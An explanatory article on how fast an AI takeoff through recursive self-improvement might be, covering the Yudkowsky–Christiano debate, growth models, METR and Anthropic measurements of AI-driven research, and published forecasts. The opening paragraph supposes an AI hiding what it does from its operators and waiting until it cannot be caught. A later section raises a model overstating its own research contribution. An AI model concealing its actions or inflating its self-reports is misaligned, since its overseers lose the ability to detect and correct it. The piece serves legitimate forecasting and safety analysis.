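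He also thought small differences in ability could cause large differences in behaviour. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would wait, since its operators might catch it, but one that could hide everything would act. He expected regulation to keep early AI from having much economic effect, so growth might stay at about 5% a year until the world ended. If he is right about that, people couldn't see even a two-year takeoff coming by watching the economy.

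### Why AI might overtake people at a human pace

Christiano's best reply to the keyhole argument was that he expected AI to contribute more and more to research until it matched human researchers, at which point it would be improving about as fast as people could improve it. He asked why AI would overtake them when its ability was doubling every ten seconds rather than every year. After the crossover, he expected AI to take roughly a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact.

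This is a reason to expect AI takeoff to start at a human pace, and Yudkowsky's comparison with temperatures leaves it out. Christiano mentioned possible doubling times that shrink from twelve months to six and then to three. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the previous one, the infinite series would take 24 months. This growth would be explosive by any definition, but it would also be a middling takeoff. The first doubling would take half of the two years, and nearly all the others would happen in the last few months. If the first doubling took one day instead, the same series would take two days.

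The keyhole argument therefore makes decades of steady self-improvement at a human pace hard to believe, but it is much weaker against a takeoff of a year or two. An unstable loop can still take that long if it starts slowly enough. Yudkowsky rejected the starting point because he doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI progress well enough to say when AI matched people. AI doing all of the AI research also sounded to him like something that would happen only after the end of the world. People have since begun trying to measure how much of that research AI already does.

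Christiano accepted that takeoff could be abrupt if people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, and started only when it was far better than the researchers it replaced. He also expected trillions of dollars to go into AI research and development beforehand, with so many competitors that no one could easily leap ahead. Yudkowsky said his model more or less ruled that out, and he thought the decisive system could well be a strange prototype that the rest of the industry had overlooked.

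Yudkowsky and Christiano can each cite the game of Go as evidence. During the first game of the 2016 match between DeepMind's AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, while that game still seemed in doubt, Yudkowsky predicted that the winner would probably take four or five of the five games, because an AI was unlikely to be almost exactly as good as a person on a date chosen in advance. AlphaGo won four. Yudkowsky joked that AI had been level with the best human players for one week in late January. Christiano thought Go had moved so fast because a large laboratory took over a problem that individual programmers had been working on, and that such a jump would be harder to repeat in a field where many companies were already spending heavily. Go shows that AI can cross the human range quickly when somebody greatly increases the effort, but one board game can't show which pattern AI research will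 follow.

### What they have said since

The two never agreed on a bet that would settle the matter before takeoff. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page on the same wiki that collects the keyhole arguments, suggests that Christiano and Yudkowsky's colleagues may disagree more about the years leading up to takeoff than about its speed. AI might visibly transform the world first and still leave people little time to experiment with safety.

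Yudkowsky now puts little weight on how long takeoff lasts, as he and Nate Soares explain in their book. But a commenter on *The Problem*, a position paper from the institute where Yudkowsky works, objected that the paper's pessimistic conclusion depends on a very fast takeoff. The commenter said people might first have three years to work with nearly human-level AI. If developers could use those years to make later systems safe, the case for near-certain catastrophe would be weaker.

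Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance in 2022, according to Astral Codex Ten. He defined fast takeoff in economic terms, and much of what he calls slow would count as middling here, since he thought AI could go from matching researchers to far surpassing them within a couple of years. On those odds, middling speeds would be among the more likely outcomes.

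## Growth models and the range of middling speeds

Yudkowsky's keyhole is only as narrow as the range of returns that would keep self-improving AI at a human pace. An equation from the economics of growth allows a rough check on how wide that range is:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the AI's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which ability rises, and k sets the pace at the start. The returns exponent, r, sets how much a gain in ability speeds up the next gain. At r = 1, doubling ability doubles the speed of progress, so ability grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. When r is above 1, the curve also reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite, and researchers usually take the singularity as a sign that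 the equation will stop describing the AI before that date.

### A worked example

Suppose ability starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate that would double it every six months (k = 1.386 a year). For any r other than 1, the time it takes to grow G-fold is

T = (1 − G^(1−r)) / (k(r − 1))

and at r = 1 it is ln(G)/k. The table gives the results for three sizes of gain. The last column is for an AI that starts with a doubling time of one week. All the figures are illustrations, since nobody knows how large a gain separates human-level AI from AI far beyond it.

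| r | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold | Millionfold, weekly doubling at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7.2 years | 21.5 years | 50 years | 10 months |
| 1 | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 4.6 months |
| 1.1 | 3.6 years | 5.4 years | 6.3 years | 2.5 months |
| 1.2 | 2.7 years | 3.4 years | 3.5 years | 7 weeks |
| 1.5 | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.4 years | 20 days |
| 2 | 0.7 years | 0.7 years | 0.7 years | 10 days |

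Exponential growth requires r to be exactly 1, which economists call a knife edge, but a middling takeoff can happen across a range of values. With a starting doubling time of six months, a millionfold gain takes between three months and three years for any r from about 1.23 to 3.9. Finishing within a month would require an r of at least 9.7, meaning that doubling ability would speed up progress about 800-fold.

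Early growth takes most of the time. At r = 1.5, the first doubling takes five months and the final tenfold gain takes just over a day.

The starting pace matters as much as r, because doubling k halves every duration. With weekly doubling at first, a takeoff of three months to three years requires an r between about 0.76 and 1.07, which is a much narrower range. An r of 1.5 now gives a takeoff of 20 days. Yudkowsky's keyhole is therefore wide if self-improvement starts at about the pace of human research, as Christiano expected, and fairly narrow if it starts much faster.

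The size of the gain affects the length of takeoff mainly when r is near or below 1. A billionfold gain takes 43 years longer than a thousandfold one at r = 0.9, but only 17 days longer at r = 1.5. People who disagree about how large the gain will be could still agree on the length of takeoff if they thought r was well above 1.

### Where the exponent comes from

Ord derives r from a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

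dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. λ describes how well research divides among more people. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Below 1, researchers duplicate some of one another's work. β describes how much harder new ideas are to find once the easy ones are gone. With a fixed number of human researchers, any β above zero keeps growth slower than exponential.

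If AI does all the research, the number of researchers depends on A. Let A be the efficiency with which AI uses computing power, and let C be the amount of computing power, so that L = CA. The equation becomes

dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

With C held constant, r = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra AI researchers contribute more than the growing difficulty takes away. For example, λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.2. Because A measures efficiency, the equation describes a growing workforce of equally clever researchers. Ord regards this model as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

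*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) use r for a different quantity, the ratio λ/β. Growth accelerates when either this ratio or the exponent exceeds 1, but their values differ. In the example above, the ratio is 1.4 and the exponent is 1.2. Putting 1.4 into the growth equation by mistake would give a millionfold gain in 1.8 years instead of 3.4.

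Chan and colleagues' central estimates of the ratio range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three branches of AI research. If the ratio stayed that high after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. This calculation assumes an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, with each doubling about a quarter shorter than the last.

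Its central values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which give an exponent of 1.39. A λ above 1 means that doubling the research workforce more than doubles progress, but Ord's version of the model caps λ at 1. With λ = 1 and the same β, the exponent would be 0.99, and the millionfold gain in the worked example would take nearly eleven years instead of under two. Takeoff could therefore be slow rather than middling if AI researchers get in one another's way.

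### Chance and uncertainty

Real discoveries arrive irregularly, so Li and colleagues replace the smooth growth curve with separate improvements that arrive at random times, and more often as ability rises. In their model, randomness makes the date of the explosion uncertain but doesn't change whether growth explodes. If each improvement doubles ability and the first takes 4.5 months on average, the singularity comes after 19 months on average. There is a 90% chance that it comes between about 10 and 32 months, so nearly all the variation stays within the middling range.

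Uncertainty about the returns matters more. Li and colleagues also try a spread of values for the ratio λ/β, with 90% of the probability between 0.727 and 2.094. Growth then has a 74% chance of accelerating. If it does, the median time to the singularity is 17 months, with a 15% chance that it takes more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten.

The same spread puts about 55% of the total probability on a singularity between three months and three years after the start, and about 0.2% on an earlier one. Yudkowsky's method of counting powers of ten gave middling takeoffs between 2% and 24%, depending on the range of durations. But Li and colleagues offer their numbers as illustrations of the mathematics, not forecasts, and starting with a doubling time of 4.5 months rules out most very fast takeoffs by assumption. The calculation shows that middling speeds are unremarkable if takeoff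 starts at a human pace, but it gives no reason to expect that it will.

It also shows how little warning a middling takeoff might give. If each improvement doubles ability, an observer who sees every improvement as it happens needs to see at least six to tell accelerating growth from steady growth with at most a 5% chance of error. By then only about a fifth of the expected time is left, or less than four months in the example. Smaller and more frequent improvements would reveal the acceleration sooner. Li and colleagues also calculate that, to have a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month response before the singularity, people would have to start while the expected doubling time was still at least 5.6 months. An AI with a doubling time of 4.5 months would already have passed that point.

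### Growth without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, where A is ability, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in finite time. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. If the speed of progress is instead proportional to A × log(A), ability rises as an exponential of an exponential, which overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

AI research might follow such a rule if A was the number of AI researchers and each one became slightly more productive as the others shared more results. Equations of the form kA^r never produce this kind of growth, and they produce exponential growth only at a single value of r. Ord argues that these cases look improbable mostly because of the choice of equation. Somebody who started with a wider family of equations would have less reason to think these cases require a precise balance. The argument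 weakens Yudkowsky's claim a little, though Ord still considers the extra zone narrow as long as improvement is continuous.

### Generation time

Improvement comes in discrete rounds, however, because developers or AIs have to design, train and test each new system before it can help to build the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. Ability can't become infinite in a finite number of rounds if each brings a finite gain, so a singularity requires infinitely many rounds in a finite period. The generation time therefore has to shrink towards zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. For example, rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/4 and so on add up to two years, but rounds of 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on add up to more than any number of years.

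An AI reaches a singularity if its ability keeps rising without limit and its rounds of improvement shorten fast enough. The size of the gains matters surprisingly little. Ord compares an AI that multiplies its ability by 2^A in every round, with the nth round lasting 1/n of a unit of time, with one that only adds 1/n to its ability, with the nth round lasting 1/n^1.01. Only the second reaches a singularity, despite its smaller gains.

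A minimum generation time doesn't make takeoff slow. Li and colleagues model a three-month delay between each improvement and its effect on research. The delay removes the singularity, but in the long run the logarithm of ability still doubles about every 6.4 months. At that rate, an AI that had improved a thousandfold would reach a millionfold improvement about 6.4 months later.

A floor can still lengthen a short takeoff a lot. If improvements in the worked example with r = 1.5 come only once every three months, and the first adds 35%, a millionfold gain takes twelve rounds, or three years, compared with 17 months under continuous improvement. At r = 2, it takes eight rounds, or two years, instead of about nine months. Rounds of a few months therefore tend to stretch takeoffs of under a year to a few years, the opposite of what one would expect from the keyhole argument.

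Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero, and describes a possible takeoff in stages. People first improve AI at a steady exponential rate. As AI takes over the research, each generation takes less time and growth speeds up. When generation times can't get any shorter, growth settles into a much faster exponential, and eventually levels off near some limit. Even a tenfold speed-up that left the shape of the curve unchanged would bring a decade of progress each year, shortening a twenty-year takeoff to two years.

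### Bottlenecks

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour, computing power or any other outside input, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition for this uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another.

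Better algorithms affect the speed of further improvement by two routes. They directly make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps it do research. Multiplying the elasticities along each route and adding the results gives a total, and acceleration sustains itself if that total is above 1. For example, if the direct elasticity is 0.4, 1% better algorithms make AI 1.5% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up research by 0.5%, then the total is 0.4 + 1.5 × 0.5 = 1.15, just above 1. In Ord's version, the direct route contributes 1 − β and the AI workforce contributes λ, so the total equals r.

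Unlike r in the simple equation, these elasticities can change during takeoff. If AI can improve only some parts of the research, progress may come in spurts. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, even making that process free would only halve the total cost. Progress then stalls until AI or people can improve the other one.

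The need for more computing power could cause longer waits. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone couldn't produce an explosion if experiments needed computing power in proportion to the largest training runs. They don't know whether experiments need that much, since researchers can already predict some results from very small ones. Cunningham and colleagues add that past improvements in algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. In an extreme case, better algorithms would eventually stop helping unless more chips became available. More capable AI could earn the money to buy more chips, but chip factories take years to build. A takeoff that depended on new factories would probably be slow, or at least at the longer end of the middling range.

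A rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that AI progress wasn't yet sustaining its own acceleration. For that to happen, research would have to become about 15% more productive with each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which the company's models gained 16 points. That comes to 9% a point, and the engineers probably overestimated the effect. But the return per point seems to be rising. If it passes 15% gradually, takeoff would begin at whatever pace research had reached by then, which would make the keyhole wide.

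People could also deliberately slow the loop. In the model that Li and colleagues use, permanently moving half of the AI workforce from capability research to safety would lengthen the time to the singularity from about 17 months to 44. To prevent the singularity and keep growth exponential, the share moved would have to rise with AI ability, reaching 47% when ability has risen tenfold and 85% when it has risen a thousandfold.

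### The time that experiments take

In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that intelligence can't remove the time needed to test ideas against reality. A smarter AI chooses better experiments, but it still has to wait for the results. Because important experiments in the physical world often take months or years, Luuk expects even a superintelligent AI to gain new powers there in a "slow explosion".

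Luuk tested the idea with simulated researchers that searched for useful discoveries by trying one hypothesis at a time. A researcher that always chose the best available hypothesis needed 9.4 units of time when tests were quick, as in software, and 902 when each test took a hundred times as long. This result follows largely from the set-up, since Luuk didn't let intelligence shorten the tests. A real AI might run thousands of experiments at once, build faster laboratories or replace some experiments with calculations.

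The simulation is more informative about how much time intelligence can save. A researcher who deliberately picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one who does so 10% of the time, if both otherwise choose at random. The advantage is smaller when most hypotheses are useful, because there are fewer wasted tests to avoid. Compulsory approvals also reduce it. In the quick-test case, adding ten steps that needed authorisation cut the cleverer researcher's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

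Luuk accepts that purely digital work is an exception, and AI research is mostly digital. The minimum time for physical experiments therefore limits the growth of AI ability less than it limits how quickly AI could use that ability to invent new materials, medicines or weapons. An AI could still be dangerous much sooner if it needed only existing knowledge, or if it could do enough harm through computer networks.

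### How takeoff could still be very fast

The strongest limit on digital self-improvement may be training time, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more for the largest runs. But developers can improve an existing model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training would shorten each run. If each round of improvement took one day instead of three months, twelve rounds would take twelve days instead of three years.

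Ord points out that some loops are already very short. An AI can redesign its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, within seconds. Improving the first stage of training takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of useful changes quickly, because they affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Chan and colleagues don't think anyone knows how much progress the shortcuts around long training runs can bring. A very fast takeoff needs a short loop that improves most of the AI's abilities, and the growth models can't rule one out.

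A sudden insight could have the same effect. In the worked example with r = 1.5, suppose that a discovery on the first day makes the AI a thousand times as capable. The rest of the millionfold gain then takes 16 days instead of 17 months. At r = 1.2 it takes eight months, and at r = 1 it takes five years. Takeoff after an insight is therefore fastest when returns are already high. The same arithmetic applies if people put off using AI for research until it is far better than they are. Christiano accepted that such a delay could make takeoff abrupt.

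Large insights don't shorten takeoff if they merely replace a larger number of small ones. In the model of Li and colleagues, ability reaches the singularity after about 25 months on average when each improvement multiplies it tenfold, and after 19 months when each improvement doubles it. The tenfold improvements take about 15 months to begin because they are rarer. An insight produces a very fast takeoff only if it comes on top of the usual pace of progress, or if people start counting the time after it has happened.

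### What the equations leave open

The value of r depends on how researchers measure ability. If one scale gives r = 1.5, a scale that squares every score gives r = 1.25 for the same AI improving on the same schedule. On the squared scale, the worked example's range of 1.23 to 3.9 would shrink to about 1.12 to 2.4. The width of the range therefore isn't a probability, and neither was Yudkowsky's count of powers of ten. Ord notes that chess programs' improvement looks linear in ordinary chess ratings but exponential in their odds of winning.

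A single number for ability also doesn't distinguish skill at tasks from skill at producing better AI. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that the first can improve without the second. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues think AI might improve at an accelerating rate on tasks with easily checked answers, including much of algorithm design, while its broader usefulness grew more slowly. Takeoff as people usually understand it would then take longer than the growth of A suggests.

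A good fit to past data doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted two thousand years of world population data to a curve that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Li and colleagues recall this example and note, writing a month before that date, that the population was still finite.

Ord's mathematics also implies that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out a singularity without strong assumptions about the growth equation, because whether growth reaches one depends on the whole future course of the curve. Monthly growth rates of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would look like the start of an explosion, but if the rate kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, ability would never become infinite. Ord suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, so that outsiders could see how quickly the rounds were shortening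 and whether they were approaching a floor.

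## Measurements and forecasts of AI self-improvement

Growth rates measured so far can give a rough estimate of how fast self-improvement would start. This starting pace matters as much in the growth models as the returns do. By late 2026, outside evaluators and some AI companies were publishing measurements of it.

### Time horizons

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Its researchers introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then have an AI attempt the same tasks. The horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve that can be written as

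P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time people need for the task, h is the AI's horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, an AI with a four-hour horizon completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. The AI may need only minutes for any of these tasks.

Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 on METR's original tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate a recent doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 they reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month around September 2027 and a working year around October 2028.

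The level of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Soon afterwards, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra had predicted a best horizon of about 24 hours at the end of 2026, and the Opus result led her to write *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her prediction, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

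*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, and AI would be improving faster than the measured trend.

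The trend by itself is also weak evidence about feedback from AI to AI research, because growing budgets, more chips and more human researchers all helped to produce it. A shrinking doubling time could even result from the horizon scale itself, since an AI that was equally good at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon without infinite ability.

### Judgment and everyday work

AI companies train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is much harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a research direction. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff didn't consider any of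 the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, got a more encouraging result from a narrower test of judgment. The test compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Perhaps Claude had become fairly good at continuing someone else's project, though models in general were still poor at starting a worthwhile one.

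In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) uses data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI to argue that benchmark horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary research. A projection based on METR's chart gives the best AI of September 2026 a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about twelve and nine minutes at the two companies. Comparing the same models reduces the gaps to 33 and 41 times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

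These figures could be too low, because staff sometimes ask for things that can't be done. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length were impossible, no AI could reach an 80% success rate at any length. Naam considers this objection and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the other two companies. Still, a gap this large is a good reason to expect AI to take over research later than the benchmarks suggest.

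A later takeoff would not necessarily take longer. If unreliability on messy work is the last thing keeping people in charge of AI research, AI may be far better than people at everything else by the time developers fix it. Christiano accepted that takeoff could be abrupt in that case.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It also proposes that the company publish how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

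The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If a model overstated its own contribution, or used a loose standard for what counts as leading rather than helping, the estimated share would rise even if the research had not changed. A constant bias would distort the level of the share more than its increase, but a newer model might rate the same work differently. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators enough access to check measurements like this one.

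Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, extrapolated from Anthropic's data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research would plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. The two published shares are too few for a precise forecast. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 90% in late 2027, while an S-shaped curve, the usual pattern when a new technology replaces an old one, reaches it in early 2027.

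The share of work that AI leads also differs from how much AI speeds up the work. If a project's steps have to be done in sequence and Claude finishes its 26% instantly, the other 74% still takes as long as before, so the project goes only 1.35 times as fast. If AI instantly did 90% of the steps, the project would go ten times as fast, and at 99% it would go a hundred times as fast. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few steps. In practice the acceleration would be less abrupt, because researchers whose steps had been automated could all work on the remaining ones.

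### Why more code doesn't mean equally faster research

By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, and each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October. Anthropic's research is unlikely to be going 45 times as fast. AI makes code so easy to produce that engineers ask for programs they would previously have done without, and a longer program may do no more than a shorter one. Experiments also still have to wait for chips and run, and somebody has to interpret the results.

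OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the same pattern. The company says its researchers are contributing code faster and running more experiments, but it doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

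In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) concluded that the company's survey of how much faster staff work with AI was weak evidence. This was because the survey had too few respondents and imprecise questions, and because METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to answer such surveys accurately.

### A direct measurement at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing so far to a direct measurement of AI speeding up AI research. For eleven weeks between August and October 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

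The main public evidence on AI self-improvement comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points about 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On that estimate, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

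The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it might help competitors. METR could publish its conclusions, but outsiders can't check most of the reasons for them.

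Anthropic itself was a little more conservative in August, when it thought AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company reaches when AI plausibly doubles the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. By November it was telling investors it might soon meet the threshold, and Cotra thought it already had.

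The result surprised Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI [recursive self-improvement] in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### What a doubled pace implies

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs, which better research doesn't enlarge. To double the total, progress in algorithms has to go perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithms in turn need both researchers and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where these matter equally,

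speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experimental computing power)

With the same computing power, research labour has to rise four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI is now making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. The company's staff informally estimate about twelve times. The agreement is weak evidence for either figure, because METR had good reasons to distrust staff estimates and Cotra's figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

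Under the same square-root relationship, another tenfold increase in research labour would make algorithmic progress only about three times as fast, unless computing power grew too. But AI labour, unlike a human workforce, can grow through more copies and better models, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

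A simple calculation shows roughly how long a takeoff might last. Suppose that getting from AI that can do nearly all AI research to AI far beyond human experts would take ten years at the 2024 and 2025 pace of progress, and that progress is already twice that fast at the start. The ten-year figure is invented, but the results don't depend on it very heavily.

| What happens to the pace of progress | Length of takeoff |
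|---|---|
| It stays at twice the old pace | 5 years |
| It doubles every year | 26 months |
| It doubles every three months | 12 months |
| It doubles every month | 5 months |
| It doubles every three or four days | 1 month |

Takeoff is middling whether the pace of progress doubles every year or every month. A very fast takeoff requires the pace to double within days from the outset, and none of the measurements is close to that. They fit Christiano's expectation that takeoff starts at close to a human pace, at least for the period before AI takes over.

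### Forecasts of how long takeoff would last

The most specific recent figure is 18 months, from the AI Futures Project's worked example with a 75% risk of AI takeover, though the project meant it only as an illustration. Davidson, who measures takeoff from a much earlier starting point, gave a 15% chance that it would last less than a year.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, from November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. His dates give only a rough idea of how long takeoff would last. If both predictions came true at about the latest date they allow, the gap between them would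 be a year or two. Takeoff would still have some way to go after that, because AI would have matched the experts but not yet far surpassed them.

The researcher Ege Erdil was more doubtful in a debate that Patel published on 27 November. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. An explosion that did this before 2029 would have to finish within about 25 months of the debate, so it would be middling or very fast. The remaining 80% includes both slow takeoffs and short ones that start later.

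Surveys of researchers have usually asked about longer periods. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI researchers how long AI would take to go from doing most human jobs as well as a typical person to greatly surpassing every human in most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. Interpolating between these answers gives a roughly 12% to 20% chance of a takeoff in under three years, including very fast takeoffs, depending on the method used.

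*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. The survey described a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research and development and, in less than five years, speeds up technological progress more than tenfold. Just over half of those who answered gave this argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. That suggests researchers took an intelligence explosion seriously well before anyone measured a doubled pace at an AI company. However, the result doesn't show how likely different durations are, and it concerns technology in general, which may change much more slowly than AI ability.

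| Forecast | From | To | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd's extrapolation (2026) | Claude leading Anthropic's research | Research close to full automation | About 6 months |
| AI Futures Project (2026) | Automated coder | AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything | 18 months, as an example |
| Patel (2026) | AI that matches the best AI researchers | AI that matches the best experts in every field | Roughly 1 to 2 years, by implication |
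| Christiano (2021) | AI that matches researchers | AI that far surpasses them | A couple of years |
| Davidson (2023) | AI able to do 20% of economic tasks | AI able to do all of them | 15% chance of under 1 year |
| Grace and colleagues (2023) | AI that does nearly all research | Technology advancing over ten times as fast | Under 5 years, if the argument is right |
| Müller and Bostrom (2012–13) | AI that can do most human jobs | AI that greatly surpasses every human in most of them | 10% within 2 years, 75% within 30 |
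| Erdil (2026) | – | AI better than any human expert | No duration; 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 |

The forecasts can't be averaged because they cover different stages of AI development. Todd's six months may end about where Bostrom's takeoff begins. Davidson's period, which runs from AI that can do 20% of tasks to AI that can do all of them, starts so early that it may already have begun. Someone who expected that whole period to take three years might expect its later part to take only one.

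### How much probability falls in the middle

Most of the recent forecasts that give a duration fall between six months and a couple of years. The older survey suggests a longer takeoff, and Erdil's late date for full automation may as well. Very fast takeoffs have little direct support, but they remain possible if AI finds a way around long training runs, which would cut the generation time from months to days.

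If a takeoff happens, a reasonable guess is that it has about a 50% chance of taking between three months and three years, counting from when AI can do nearly all AI research. It has perhaps a 10% chance of being faster and a 40% chance of being slower. The 2012–13 survey alone would put the chance of this middling speed below 20%, while the AI Futures Project's example would put it well above half. People who expect something dramatic are more likely to publish takeoff forecasts, which is a reason to lean towards the lower figures.

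Even a 20% chance of a middling takeoff is far too high to ignore. Yudkowsky's objection holds only if such a takeoff is so improbable that its danger hardly matters, and neither the measurements nor the forecasts support that. They show that a middling takeoff could well occur, but not that it would be more dangerous than a shorter or longer one.

### A loop that has not yet closed

All these measurements come from research in which people still choose the problems, judge the results and approve the large training runs. The trends can't show what will happen once AI does those things too. The switch might make progress much faster by removing the slowest part of the process, but it might also expose a shortage of chips or useful experiments that hadn't mattered while people were slower.

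One year of doubled progress is consistent with every row of the calculation above except perhaps the last. It is also consistent with a one-time gain, in which coding agents made researchers faster but better agents add little more. To tell these cases apart, evaluators would need to measure whether each new generation of AI speeds up research by more than the last one did, after accounting for growth in computing power and staff. METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration is a first attempt at this, but most of the reasoning behind it is secret.

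Surveys of AI researchers don't supply the missing evidence. The researchers know a great deal about building AI, but none of them has watched AI build its own successors without people. When they give a 10% chance to a takeoff of under two years, they are judging how sound an argument is, with no past takeoffs to check their estimates against.

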